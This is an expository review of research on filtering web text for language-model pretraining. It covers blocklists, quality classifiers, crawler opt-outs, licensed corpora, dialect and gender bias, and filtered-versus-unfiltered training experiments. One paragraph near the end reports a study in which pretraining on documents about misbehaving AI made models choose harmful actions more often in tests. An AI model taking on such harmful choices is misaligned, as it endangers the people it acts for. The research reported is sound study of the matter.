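Stranisci and Hardmeier emphasise that filters for harmful text make women less visible in training data by removing more mentions of them. C4's blocklist does this, but it only reduces women's share of mentions from 21.5% to 21.2%. The quality classifiers raise that share, and the one based on Reddit links raises it to 24.7%. A developer who used both kinds of filter could easily end up with a larger share of mentions of women than in the crawl.

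Part of the blocklist's effect on women comes from removing what it was designed to remove. Among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which was not in the top five before filtering. The figures also describe the people a page mentions, not who wrote it.

Quality classifiers are a poor substitute for harm filters. The Wikipedia-based classifier removed 15% of all sentences but less than 10% of those that the harm filters had flagged. The one based on Reddit links removed 45% of all sentences but only 31% of the flagged ones.

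A follow-up study, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), reported much larger gaps between groups. Among sentences that at least one of the study's four filters flagged, C4's blocklist flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. For women and men, the rates were 61.4% and 47.3%.

Suppose that 1,000 sentences mention each of two groups, and that the four filters together flag 50 from each. If the blocklist flagged 38 of the 50 in one group and 24 of the 50 in the other, its rates would be 76% and 48%, but a developer who used all four filters would remove 5% of the sentences about each group. The published rates show that sentences about transgender people tend to fail because of words on the blocklist, but not how much more often the filters remove those sentences.

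The study also asked two linguistics students to judge, for each of 500 of the sentences, whether they would remove it, and they would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter had flagged. For example, the toxicity classifier used for the Dolma dataset had flagged a sentence about how doctors scrape a wart to look at the blood clots inside, which the students would have kept. The 88.5% is not an estimate of the filters' error rate on the web, because the team deliberately chose many sentences on which automated systems disagreed. The students also judged single sentences, while many developers remove whole pages.

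### What raises a page's score

Audits of existing pages can't easily separate style from content, because people who write about different things also write differently. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb pages in Wikipedia's style, with instructions to change only the presentation and keep the information. They then scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two similar ones that Nvidia built for its Nemotron-CC dataset.

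| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Share of pages that passed only after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The last column uses a cutoff of 3, which FineWeb-Edu's developers chose. The paper's abstract gives about 7% for FineWeb-Edu, but its detailed results give 6%. The 7% figure seems to be for NemoCurator Mixtral.

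Rewriting raised the average FineWeb-Edu score in all 26 subject areas tested. Scores also differed between subjects before rewriting, with science among the highest, as expected from an educational filter.

The experiment shows that presentation can change whether a page is kept, but it doesn't isolate the effect of Wikipedia's style. A rewrite may also remove leftover menus, repair broken sentences and put facts in a sensible order, which could make a page more useful to learn from. The pair tested no other style of rewriting, so some of the increase may come from the polish that a language model gives any text. For most pages the increase was also too small to change the decision, since the average score stayed far below the cutoff.

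The classifier may have learned some of this tendency from the language model that rated its training data. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked master's students to rate 100 pages using FineWeb-Edu's instructions, with three students rating each page. Their ratings averaged 0.77 points lower than those of Llama 3.1, a slightly later version of that model. The study used the pages whose classifier scores had changed the most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages. Developers could correct for uniform overrating by raising the cutoff. That would not fix the bias if the model overrates some kinds of page more than others, and the average gap doesn't show whether it does.

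Length can also act as a proxy for quality, and whether a filter favours long or short documents depends on its reference corpus. The rebuilt GPT-3 filter favours long articles, perhaps because its reference corpus includes whole books. The OpenOrca classifier favours short pages, because OpenOrca's documents are shorter than typical web pages. When Nait Saada and colleagues used KnowledgePile, a collection of knowledge-heavy web text, the classifier showed no dependence on length. The length of a detailed account of living with lupus could therefore raise its score under one filter and lower it under another.

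They also compared the texts' embeddings, lists of numbers that represent what a text is about. The group of pages with the highest scores was often not the closest to the reference corpus, even when that corpus consisted of questions from a benchmark. An auditor therefore has to examine the pages a filter selects, because reading its reference corpus won't show what it keeps.

### Unequal removal and its possible effects

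Removal rates may differ because some groups' pages contain more useless text. If 40% of one group's pages and 5% of another's were spam, a filter that removed all the spam and nothing else would have removal rates of 40% and 5%, close to those of C4's blocklist for African American and white-aligned English. To tell such a filter from a biased one, an auditor needs to know how often it removes useful pages from each group. None of these audits measured that on a random sample. The checks they did make suggest that useless text and bias each explain part of the difference, since the removed pages included search-term lists and pornography as well as medical advice and discussions of marriage law.

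Lucy and colleagues add that removal does not always harm writers, since some may not want a company to train on their pages. They also tested each filter by itself, but developers use several in a row, which can strengthen any preference the filters share.

A biased removal rate does not directly produce biased behaviour. C4's blocklist reduced the share of pages labelled African American English from about 0.11% to 0.07%, so it can hardly have changed the variety of English that a model uses by default. If the blocklist had removed pages at random within each variety, it would have left fewer examples of African American English but equally representative ones, as with the lupus filter that selected on group alone. The changes in grammar show that the removal was not random in this sense. A user who writes to the model in African American English may therefore be affected more by which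 texts remain than by how many.

How much such changes matter also depends on the number of examples left. C4 still has about 280,000 pages labelled African American English, while FineWeb-Edu has about 16,000, despite containing five times as many documents as C4. Dodge and colleagues expected models trained on filtered text to do worse on writing by and about minorities, but did not train any to test this.

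## Websites that block crawlers and corpora limited to licensed text

Some pages never reach a quality filter because the website's owner tells AI companies not to crawl them. Owners do this in robots.txt, a public file that lists which crawlers may visit which parts of a site. Blocking crawlers can bias a training corpus in the same way that refusals to answer can bias a survey.

Some developers go further and use only text documented as openly licensed or free of copyright. This requirement excludes copyrighted text whose owners have not granted an open licence, even if they allow crawling in robots.txt.

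### Which websites refuse

Until 2023, few websites blocked AI crawlers. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) used archived robots.txt files to trace restrictions on the websites behind three public datasets, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. In mid-2023, about 1% of the datasets' tokens came from sites that fully blocked at least one of the main AI developers or web archives. By April 2024, the share was 5–7%. Among the roughly 4,000 largest sources, the share rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33%, and for news sites in that group it reached nearly 45%. Longpre and colleagues expected crawls that obey robots.txt to shift away from news, forums and social media, and towards shopping sites and organisations' websites.

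Terms of service restrict far more text, around half of all tokens in the three datasets, but most crawlers ignore them.

*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) examines the robots.txt files of the million most visited websites, which account for 95% of page loads in Chrome. The study uses files downloaded in September 2025 and older versions from Common Crawl, going back to January 2023. OpenAI's training crawler, GPTBot, was blocked by 10.6% of the sites and by 25.2% of the top thousand. Only 4.0% of the million blocked Google's search crawler, so most of the sites that blocked GPTBot still allowed Google's search crawler.

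Of 3,668 news outlets rated by Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades outlets for accuracy and political leaning, 34.2% blocked GPTBot. The rate differed greatly between groups of outlets.

| Rating | Share of outlets blocking GPTBot |
|---|---|
| *Factual reporting* | |
| High | 55.4% |
| Mixed | 8.4% |
| Low | 3.7% |
| *Political leaning* | |
| Neutral | 58.0% |
| Left-leaning | 19.6% |
| Right-leaning | 4.1% |

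If a crawler that obeys robots.txt started with 100 outlets rated high for factual reporting and 100 rated low, it could visit about 45 of the high-rated outlets and 96 of the low-rated ones. The high-rated share would fall from 50% to 32%. Weighting by type of website would not correct this, because even among news sites, the more accurate ones are more likely to block crawlers.

The gap may also be widening. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) tracked robots.txt files from September 2023 to May 2025 and found that reputable news sites kept adding AI crawlers to their blocklists, while misinformation sites mostly did not change theirs.

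The bias also differs between AI companies. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Washington Post*, *Le Monde* and several other newspapers allowed OpenAI's crawlers but blocked those of its competitors, a difference they attribute to licensing deals. A developer without such deals loses access to more of the professional press.

### How far to trust the ratings

Media Bias/Fact Check's grades are its reviewers' judgements, and its political scale is centred on the United States. Each grade covers a whole outlet, so a careful article in a low-rated outlet counts as low-rated. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti do not discuss these limits.

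They also do not adjust for an outlet's size or income. High-rated outlets may be more likely to have lawyers and to have subscriptions to protect. In Longpre and colleagues' sample, 24.6% of the largest sources had a paywall, compared with 1.6% of randomly chosen sites. An outlet's accuracy might therefore have little to do with why it refuses crawlers. The accurate text would be missing either way, but a developer trying to correct the bias would need to know the reason.

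A second measure of a site's politics uses its audience instead of reviewers' judgements. Earlier researchers had linked half a million Twitter accounts to US voter registrations and scored each website by the mix of Democrats and Republicans who shared it. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti collected robots.txt files for 15,200 of these sites. Of the sites with a politically balanced audience, 18.5% blocked GPTBot, compared with 7.3% of strongly Democratic sites and 7.0% of strongly Republican ones. In September 2022, before the wave of AI blocking, balanced and partisan sites blocked Common Crawl at nearly the same rate (2.6% and 3.0%). This is good evidence that balanced sites reacted more strongly to AI companies. It does not show that their articles are neutral, since people of both parties also share non-political pages such as recipes and football results.

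Blocking favours both political extremes about equally on this measure, but it favours the right much more than the left on the Media Bias/Fact Check ratings. Predictions that blocking will push a model in one political direction therefore depend on which measure is used.

### FineWeb between 2020 and 2025

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also compared the text that FineWeb took from Common Crawl in 2020 and in 2025. The share of tokens from outlets with high factual ratings fell from 0.46% to 0.26%. The share from outlets rated strongly partisan rose from 19.3% to 24.8% on the right and from 18.9% to 22.4% on the left.

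Those partisan shares are probably shares of the text from rated outlets, although the paper doesn't say so. They can hardly be shares of all of FineWeb, which also contains text from shops, blogs and manuals. Measured with the audience scores instead, the partisan share rose from 27.7% to 31.0%, an increase of 12%. The paper's discussion section gives much larger increases between the periods before and after 2023, of 54.6% for the left and 43.5% for the right. It doesn't explain the difference, so the direction of the change is better established than its size.

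Blocking may not have caused all of this. Partisan sites may have published more, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti do not claim that blocking was the cause.

They also expected that losing good sources might lower FineWeb's educational quality, so they scored 10,000 passages from each release since 2015 with the FineWeb-Edu classifier. The share of tokens in passages that met the cutoff score of 3 rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% afterwards. A developer who relied on this score would have concluded that the data were improving, even though the most accurate news outlets were disappearing from them.

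The loss of text from high-rated outlets could hardly have changed the quality score. Even if all the text had passed the cutoff, losing that 0.2% of FineWeb would have lowered the pass rate by only about 0.2 percentage points. The classifier also doesn't check facts, so detecting the change required a separate record of where the text came from.

Copies of pages collected before sites blocked crawlers soften the effect of blocking for now. In Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's sample of FineWeb-Edu text from before 2024, more than 20% of tokens came from pages that sites had since barred Common Crawl from collecting. Developers who keep the old copies still have this text, though it becomes more dated each year. Applying today's refusals to the whole archive would remove it immediately.

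### Training with and without the blocked websites

In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) removed from FineWeb-Edu every page whose site blocked AI crawlers as of January 2025, which eliminated 8% of the tokens. Most of the websites that lost the most pages covered news, science and technology, or health. The mix of topics and formats barely changed, apart from somewhat less news and science and more personal blogs.

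They then trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, one with the blocked pages and one without. The model trained with the blocked pages averaged 42.5% across ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, and the model trained without them averaged 42.8%. Also removing 1,158 news publishers, whether or not they had opted out, gave an average of 42.6%. The model without news did no worse on questions about recent changes to facts or about political claims.

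Republication probably explains part of this. Fan and colleagues searched both datasets for long word sequences from *New York Times* articles. Removing the blocked sites only reduced the share of documents with a match from 0.354% to 0.267%, because other sites had copied the articles. Surveys have no close equivalent, because other people can't usually supply the answers of someone who refuses to respond.

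Researchers looked for gaps by subject by continuing to train a model on 100 billion more tokens, after it had been trained on 1.6 trillion tokens without blocked pages. In some runs, they restored the blocked pages from one subject.

| Blocked pages put back | Test | Score without them | Score with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | Facts from Reuters articles | 65.1% | 64.6% |
| News | Facts that change over time | 52.8% | 54.1% |
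| Medicine | Biomedical research (PubMedQA) | 61.4% | 63.0% |
| Medicine | Public-health and scientific claims | 44.5% | 46.9% |
| Mathematics and science | School and college science | 90.0% | 90.0% |

Fan and colleagues conclude that only medicine shows a consistent gap, but even that evidence is weak. The 1.6-point gain on PubMedQA amounts to eight of the 500 questions in its standard test set. In a shorter version of the experiment, putting the medical pages back lowered the PubMedQA score by 0.4 points and raised the other medical score by 0.6. Larger models might make more use of specialist text than these small ones did.

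The experiment doesn't test whether blocking makes a model more partisan. All its tests have right answers, and a model can correctly name the winner of an election while describing the result in one side's language. The experiment also started from FineWeb-Edu, where an educational filter had already removed most news and opinion. Blocking could therefore noticeably change a model's tone or political slant even though the gap in knowledge is near zero.

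### What licensed text consists of

A licence requirement changes the data much more than blocking does. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of about 2 trillion tokens, all openly licensed or out of copyright. It compares the collection with the thousand largest websites in FineWeb and reports that less than 2% of pages and 1% of domain names overlapped. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) built a mostly English collection from 30 sources and trained the Comma models on a weighted mixture of them.

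| Kind of text | Common Corpus | Common Pile training mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Old books and newspapers | 44% | 2% |
| Government, law, finance and patents | 20% | 9% |
| Research papers | 14% | 34% |
| Code and programmers' discussions | 14% | 20% |
| Wikis, question-and-answer sites, other web text and the rest | 7% | 36% |

A few institutions supply much of Common Corpus. US patent documents, newspapers digitised by the US Library of Congress, and papers found through OpenAlex, a catalogue of research, each provide about a tenth of its tokens. English makes up 48% of the collection, French 14% and German 6%. Latin has sixteen times as many tokens as Chinese, because European libraries have scanned many old Latin books and the corpus includes cultural material only from institutions in Europe and the United States.

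Copyright law also skews these corpora towards old text. For many of the European collections, Langlais and colleagues kept only titles published before 1884, to be sure that the copyright had expired. A model trained mainly on this material would probably write more formally and, by default, give outdated information and express older attitudes. For example, a medical book from 1880 would usually describe lupus as a disease of the skin. The recent research papers in the corpus should keep the model from repeating this mistake when a prompt is clearly about modern medicine, but the mistake is more likely when the prompt is vague.

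Langlais and colleagues acknowledge that many of the old texts fall short of modern ethical standards. They filtered the collection with a classifier trained to detect violence and prejudice, including racism and sexism. Filtering may remove the worst passages but leave assumptions that a text never states outright, such as who is expected to be a doctor. They tested their own models on grammar, story endings and simple cause and effect, so the idea that the models have a Victorian outlook remains a prediction.

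The Common Pile shows that licensed text need not be old. About half of it dates from 2020 or later, leaving aside a few sources without reliable dates. Its typical author is a scientist or programmer rather than a nineteenth-century journalist. Weighting also changed its balance a great deal. Patents made up 36% of the cleaned text by size, but Kandpal and colleagues used only a quarter of them and repeated many other sources six times, which cut the patent share to 4%. News made up 0.04% of the training mixture.

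Informal writing about everyday life is scarce in both collections. Medicine accounts for about 39% of the papers in the Common Pile's main source of research papers, more than any other field, so a model could learn a lot about lupus from them. But the training data would include few patients' descriptions of their own fatigue, because hardly anyone attaches a licence to a forum post.

Kandpal and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters, each on 28 billion tokens from a different dataset. The model trained on licensed text from their Common Pile scored 29.5% on the academic benchmark MMLU, compared with 29.1% for one trained on FineWeb. It scored lower than the FineWeb model on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene (39.9% against 48.2%), and on PIQA, which tests practical tasks around the house (65.8% against 73.4%). They suggest that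 the lower scores arise because the Common Pile has too few personal blogs, tutorials and pages about hobbies and sports. The experiment can't isolate that cause, because the licensed mixture also contains a lot of code and repeats many documents. But the pattern is what one would expect if licences select for formal writing.

### Errors in the licence records

Requiring documented licences selects for good records as well as for certain kinds of text. Many websites show their licence only as an image, which a search for the words "CC BY" misses. Other pages carry a licence that covers only one photograph, not the text around it. People also repost copyrighted work under a licence they had no right to give.

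Kandpal and colleagues checked the licensing of the thousand largest websites in their crawl by hand and kept 537. They rejected OpenAlex because its licence records contain errors, whereas Common Corpus takes almost 10% of its tokens from papers that OpenAlex lists as open. Two developers who both promise licensed text can end up with different data because they require different amounts of proof that a text is licensed.

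### Laws on documenting training data

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The Act's timetable allows the European Commission to impose fines from August 2026 and gives developers until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025. The Act also requires developers to have a policy for respecting copyright owners who opt out of data mining. California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a description of their training datasets, including their sources and whether they contain copyrighted material.

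Neither law limits developers to licensed text. But a company that must publicly describe its sources has a reason to prefer those it can defend in court, and the EU's opt-out rule gives it a reason to obey robots.txt.

### Two pressures in opposite directions

Crawler blocking mostly removes professional writing, such as journalism and medical publishing, while a licence requirement mostly keeps institutional writing, such as research papers and court decisions. A developer subject to both can't tell from this alone whether the final data will be more or less institutional than the web.

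In the earlier pool of 600 institutional and 400 other lupus documents, 50% call the fatigue manageable. The blocking and licensing rates used here are invented. If half of the institutional documents and a tenth of the others are on sites that block the crawler, 300 institutional and 360 other documents remain, and the share calling the fatigue manageable falls to 43%. If the developer instead applies a licence requirement that keeps 30% of the institutional documents and 5% of the others, the share rises to 65%.

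If both rules apply and work independently, the share is 62%. But if the licence requirement kept 20% of the other documents instead of 5%, perhaps because a large patient forum had adopted an open licence, the share would be 48%, slightly below the original 50%. One forum's choice of licence could therefore reverse the bias, so a developer has to measure the retention rates for each group to know which group the bias favours.

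## Training experiments that compare filtered and unfiltered data

Researchers test whether a filter changes a model by training two or more models that differ only in the filter applied to their training data. Because training is expensive, most of the models in these experiments have between 300 million and 2 billion parameters, far fewer than the best commercial models.

The results depend partly on what the researchers hold constant. In some experiments, every model trains on the same amount of text, so a stricter filter requires drawing on more of the crawl. These experiments measure how useful the remaining pages are on average. In others, every model starts from the same crawl, so a strict filter leaves little text and the model has to train on it many times. These experiments also measure the effect of losing text, so the same filter can improve results in one kind of experiment and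 worsen them in the other.

Several of the studies measure a model's loss, its average surprise at each token of a test text:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n,

where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. A lower loss is better. The unit is the nat, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss.

### Stricter filtering helps up to a point

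*An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* copied GPT-3's filter, using an open imitation of WebText as the reference corpus. It varied the parameter of GPT-3's random rule to produce six versions of the filter, which discarded between 41% and 93% of documents. It then trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 40 gigabytes of the text each version kept and tested each model on 13 tasks.

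Average accuracy rose and then fell as the filter became stricter. On almost every task, some milder filter beat the strictest one tested, which was milder than the filter used for GPT-3. Accuracy on some tasks was close to chance, so the rise and fall of the average is better established than the best setting for any one task.

The paper's explanation is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once people select hard for it. The classifier favors documents similar to pages that Reddit users link to, and this similarity tracks quality only up to a point. To test the explanation, the paper used other classifiers to measure the shares of documents that resembled books or the abstracts of medical papers. The share of book-like documents stayed steady until the filter had discarded about 60% of the crawl, then fell sharply. The share resembling medical abstracts began to fall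 even earlier. Both shares should have risen as the filter became stricter if it simply preferred good writing. A strict filter of this kind could therefore remove research on lupus as well as patients' posts about it.

Nait Saada and colleagues also gave every model the same amount of text. They trained models with 350 million parameters on text selected from RedPajama-V2 using five reference corpora, and tested them on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Accuracy generally rose as the filter became stricter, although it dipped at the strictest settings when the reference corpus was about mathematics. But as described earlier, strict filters usually made the models worse at predicting the reference corpus.

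To explain how both could happen, the team divided one reference corpus, KnowledgePile, into ten groups by classifier score. As the filter became stricter, the model's loss fell steadily on the top-scoring group and rose sharply on the bottom one. The top-scoring group was also the most similar to the ARC-Easy benchmark, so a developer who looked only at that benchmark would not have noticed that the model was getting worse at part of the corpus chosen as the standard of quality.

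### Quality filters and toxicity filters

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each. For the filtering experiments, they started from a version of C4 made without its blocklist. They tested a quality classifier that Google had used for PaLM, with Wikipedia, books and a few websites as its reference corpus. They also tested filters based on Perspective API, a service that scores text for insults, profanity and threats. In these experiments, a stricter filter left less text to train on.

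The team then trained the models further on question answering and tested them on about 30 sets of questions.

| Pages removed from C4 | Share of C4 left | Average change in question-answering score |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quality scores, mild filter | 91% | +2.5% |
| Lowest quality scores, strict filter | 46% | +0.7% |
| Highest quality scores | 73% | −3.1% |
| Highest toxicity scores, mild filter | 95% | −0.7% |
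| Highest toxicity scores, strict filter | 61% | −2.7% |
| Lowest toxicity scores | 92% | +1.7% |

The quality filters increased both the models' toxic output and their ability to recognise toxic text. The toxicity filters reduced both. A developer who wants a model to moderate a forum would therefore want different filters from one who wants a model to write for children.

Longpre and colleagues suggest that the toxicity filters may have lowered the question-answering scores just by removing text. That seems unlikely to be the whole reason, because the strict quality filter removed even more text and still raised the average score slightly.

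In this data, the most toxic documents had higher quality scores than the least toxic ones, and books had high quality scores despite containing more profanity and sex than other sources. This may be why quality filtering increased toxic output, but the explanation is incomplete, because removing the pages with the highest quality scores also increased toxic output.

The effects on particular subjects were also hard to predict from what the filter removed. The mild quality filter improved answers to biomedical questions by 6.1%, even though biomedical text tends to get low quality scores. Books get high scores, but every quality filter made answers to questions about books worse, by up to 6.7%. Evidence that a filter removes medical pages is therefore not enough to conclude that the resulting model will answer medical questions less well.

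Longpre and colleagues also removed whole sources from the Pile, a collection of 22 datasets. Removing whole sources is closer to a documentation requirement, which can exclude a source however well written it is. Removing the books, 7% of the text, lowered question-answering scores by 2.7%. Removing the social media, 1% of the text, raised them by 0.4%. Models trained without the books also produced less toxic text, while those trained without Wikipedia produced more.

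Another of their experiments tested whether later training can undo the effects of a choice made in pretraining. They trained four models on web text collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, then trained each one further on tasks with examples from known years. Even when the later examples came from the same year as the test, each year between the pretraining text and the test lowered scores by an average of 0.4 points. This suggests that training on modern examples might not fully update a model whose pretraining text is old, although none of the four models was pretrained on anything like the nineteenth-century material in Common Corpus.

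A toxicity filter may not be the best way to reduce toxic output. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4 and on three filtered versions of it. They sampled 25 continuations of each ordinary prompt from each model and counted how often at least one of the 25 was toxic.

| Method | Share of C4 used for training | Prompts with at least one toxic continuation |
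|---|---|---|
| No further filtering | 100% | 44% |
| Mild filter on the training text | 85% | 28% |
| Medium filter on the training text | 57% | 20% |
| Strict filter on the training text | 22% | 17% |
| Filter on the model's output | 100% | 5% |

The output filter let the model generate up to four continuations and selected one with a low toxicity score. It lowered toxicity scores more than even the strictest data filter, without removing any training text. These scores come from Perspective API, which was also used to select the training text for the filtered models. Human raters agreed that the methods reduced toxicity, but often disagreed with the high scores that Perspective API still gave some of the output.

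### FineWeb-Edu against DCLM-Baseline

The best filter also depends on the test. In *SmolLM2*, Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues (2025) compared FineWeb-Edu with DCLM-Baseline before training a small model for Hugging Face. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 350 billion tokens from each dataset and from mixtures of the two.

| Test | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM-Baseline | 60% FineWeb-Edu, 40% DCLM-Baseline |
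|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 37.5 | 35.5 | 37.0 |
| ARC (school science) | 57.5 | 53.5 | 56.0 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 41.9 | 40.8 | 41.9 |
| HellaSwag (everyday scenes) | 60.1 | 62.3 | 62.2 |
| CommonsenseQA (common sense) | 36.2 | 40.1 | 38.5 |
| PIQA (practical tasks) | 76.2 | 76.9 | 76.4 |

FineWeb-Edu did better on the three tests that resemble schoolwork, and DCLM-Baseline did better on the three about everyday life. Ben Allal and colleagues attribute this to DCLM-Baseline's more varied and conversational text. HellaSwag and PIQA were also the tests on which the Common Pile's licensed text did worse than FineWeb. Selecting formal or educational writing seems to deprive a model of some everyday knowledge, though a simple mixture of the two datasets recovered much of it here. The comparison included no model trained on unfiltered data, so it shows how the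 two filters differ but not how either compares with no filtering.

The team did compare filtered and unfiltered computer code. They used a language model's ratings to select educational, well-documented code, which reduced 450 billion tokens in 15 programming languages to about 125 billion. Starting from a model already trained on 3 trillion tokens, they trained one copy on the original code and another on the selection. On a standard set of programming problems, training on the selection instead of the original code raised the score from 20.7 to 25.6 for Python and from 16.7 to 24.8 for C++. "Well-documented" here means that the code explains itself, not that anyone recorded who wrote it, so the result is evidence for a quality filter but provides little evidence about documentation requirements.

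### When unfiltered text wins

Mohri and colleagues asked how low a model's loss could go on each version of a crawl with unlimited computation. They used the sample of 670 million tokens and the five filters from the earlier table of retention rates. The filters kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of the sample, and the strictest, DCLM-Baseline, left about 14 million tokens.

They then trained models of several sizes on each version for increasing lengths of time, with repeated passes over the text. Their main measure was the average loss on samples from C4, FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia, a collection of texts written by a language model.

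A model with 15 million parameters did worse when trained on the unfiltered text than on the text from the four looser filters, and further training seemed unlikely to change that. But models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better with the unfiltered text than with any filtered version, and larger models needed less training to reach that point. The lowest loss, 3.37, came from a model with 1 billion parameters trained on unfiltered text, and larger models would probably have done better.

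Fourteen million tokens may be too few for a fair test of DCLM-Baseline, so Mohri and colleagues also tested it with 100 million, more than the 87 million that the RefinedWeb rules left. Unfiltered text still gave better results when the model was large enough and trained for long enough.

These results are consistent with the experiments that favoured filtering. Those experiments mostly trained each model on a fixed amount of text, with about one pass through it, so every page of junk took the place of something more useful. Mohri and colleagues' longest runs were long enough to repeat all the data many times, and the models trained on filtered data ran out of new text.

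To explain why size matters, they analyse a simple model trained on several unrelated tasks. If the inputs show which task is which, a model with enough capacity learns each task as well as it would alone. A smaller model can't learn them all as well. On this account, a large language model can learn from spam without the spam affecting its predictions about ordinary prose. The team notes that this fits an earlier study of artificial data, in which junk greatly reduced how much knowledge a model could store.

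They also derive when a filter should improve a model's answer to a factual question. Let p be the share of relevant training documents that give the right answer, and let k_right and k_wrong be the filter's retention rates for documents with right and wrong answers. For an idealised model that repeats answers in proportion to how often it has seen them, the filter lowers the loss on the right answer by

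−ln(p + (1 − p) × k_wrong / k_right).

This is positive only if the filter keeps right answers more often than wrong ones. For the medical genetics questions described earlier, p is about 0.92. A filter that kept right answers twice as often as wrong ones would lower the loss by only 0.04 nats, and a perfect filter would lower it by 0.08. A filter that kept right answers half as often as wrong ones would raise the loss by 0.07. Filtering for facts gains little when most of the text is already right.

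### The forecast for the whole of Common Crawl

A sample of 670 million tokens is tiny compared with the 240 trillion in the full pool, and the team found that unfiltered text needs more training to outperform filtered text as the pool grows. They compared unfiltered text with text that passed the RefinedWeb rules, using pools of up to 10 billion tokens and models of up to 7 billion parameters. A model with 1 billion parameters needed about one pass through the unfiltered pool to do better than with filtered text at 670 million tokens, three passes at 2 billion and ten at 10 billion. On the largest pool, a model with 80 million parameters never did as well with unfiltered text as with filtered text. Larger models needed fewer passes.

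Mohri and colleagues fitted curves to these results and extended them to the full pool. One version assumed that a large training run uses 600 training tokens for each parameter, and the other assumed four passes through the pool. Under both assumptions, they estimated that unfiltered data would start to outperform data filtered with the RefinedWeb rules at around 10³⁰ operations. That is about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs so far, and ten times one forecast for 2030.

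The two versions use the same amount of computation but describe very different models. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so 10³⁰ operations at 600 tokens per parameter means a model with 17 trillion parameters, trained on the crawl about 42 times over. With only four passes over the crawl, the model would have about 170 trillion parameters. The full pool is 24,000 times the size of the largest one tested. The fitted lines match the measured points closely, but a good fit over such a small range is weak evidence about a model thousands of times larger. The forecast is best read as a sign that filtering will remain worthwhile for most developers for some time.

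The experiment is also limited because all three test collections were already curated. This makes the main result more impressive in one way, since models trained on unfiltered text were better even at predicting the kind of text that filters keep. But the experiment did not measure how well the models predict the pages that filters remove. A model trained on unfiltered text might predict a short, unpunctuated post about lupus much better than one trained on filtered text, with little effect on its average loss on C4.

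The team also ran three question-answering benchmarks, which gave noisier results with roughly the same trends. The team did not measure toxicity or dialect, or train any of the models to follow instructions or satisfy human preferences. The results therefore show what models can predict, but provide little evidence of how a finished assistant would behave.

### Toxic text and text about AI

Removing toxic text might make a model's behaviour harder to control later. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* by training models with about 1 billion parameters on C4 mixed with different amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. Training on more 4chan text made the models' output more toxic at first. But it also gave the models a more distinct internal representation of toxicity, which made the toxicity easier to remove.

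The researchers removed the toxicity by adjusting the models' internal activity while the models generated text. After that, models that had seen toxic text balanced low toxicity and general ability better than models trained on clean text alone. This fits Longpre and colleagues' finding that toxicity filters made models worse at recognising toxic text. The benefit depends on the adjustment, since without it the extra toxic text only made the output worse. The experiment also used small models and deliberately added toxic text, so the result may not hold for a large model trained on a whole crawl.

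Training text about AI can also affect how a model behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on different mixtures of text about AI systems. Adding artificial documents about AI systems that behave badly made the models choose harmful actions more often in tests. Adding documents about well-behaved AI systems reduced the rate of harmful choices from 45% to 9%. Later training the models to be helpful assistants weakened these effects but did not remove them.

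This is strong evidence that the content of pretraining text can affect how a model behaves as well as what it knows. Whether an ordinary quality filter has a similar effect depends on whether it keeps more of one kind of text about AI than the other. A filter that favoured encyclopedia articles over science fiction might create that imbalance, but the experiment was not designed to measure this.

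### Do filters make models worse at dialects and slang?

The audits showed that many filters disproportionately remove text labelled African American English. It is harder to establish that this removal makes models worse at African American English.

Some of the earliest evidence comes from changes made after pretraining. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tried several ways to reduce the toxicity of GPT-2 medium, an OpenAI model with about 350 million parameters. One method trained the model further on comments that annotators had judged harmless, which works much like a filter. Others steered the model as it generated text.

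The team tested the models on harmless tweets in African American English and on white-aligned English versions of the same tweets. Perplexity rose on both, but more on the African American English. It also rose more on tweets that mentioned minority identities, by a factor of 4.3 with one steering method, compared with 2.1 on the white-aligned tweets. With another method, which had adjustable strength, perplexity on African American English went from about three times that on white-aligned English before steering to almost 400 times at the strongest setting.

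Xu and colleagues trace this to the labels. Annotators who don't know African American English often mistake it for abuse, and many abusive comments mention minorities. A method trained on such labels learns to avoid both abuse and mentions of the people it targets. A pretraining filter trained on these labels could have the same effect.

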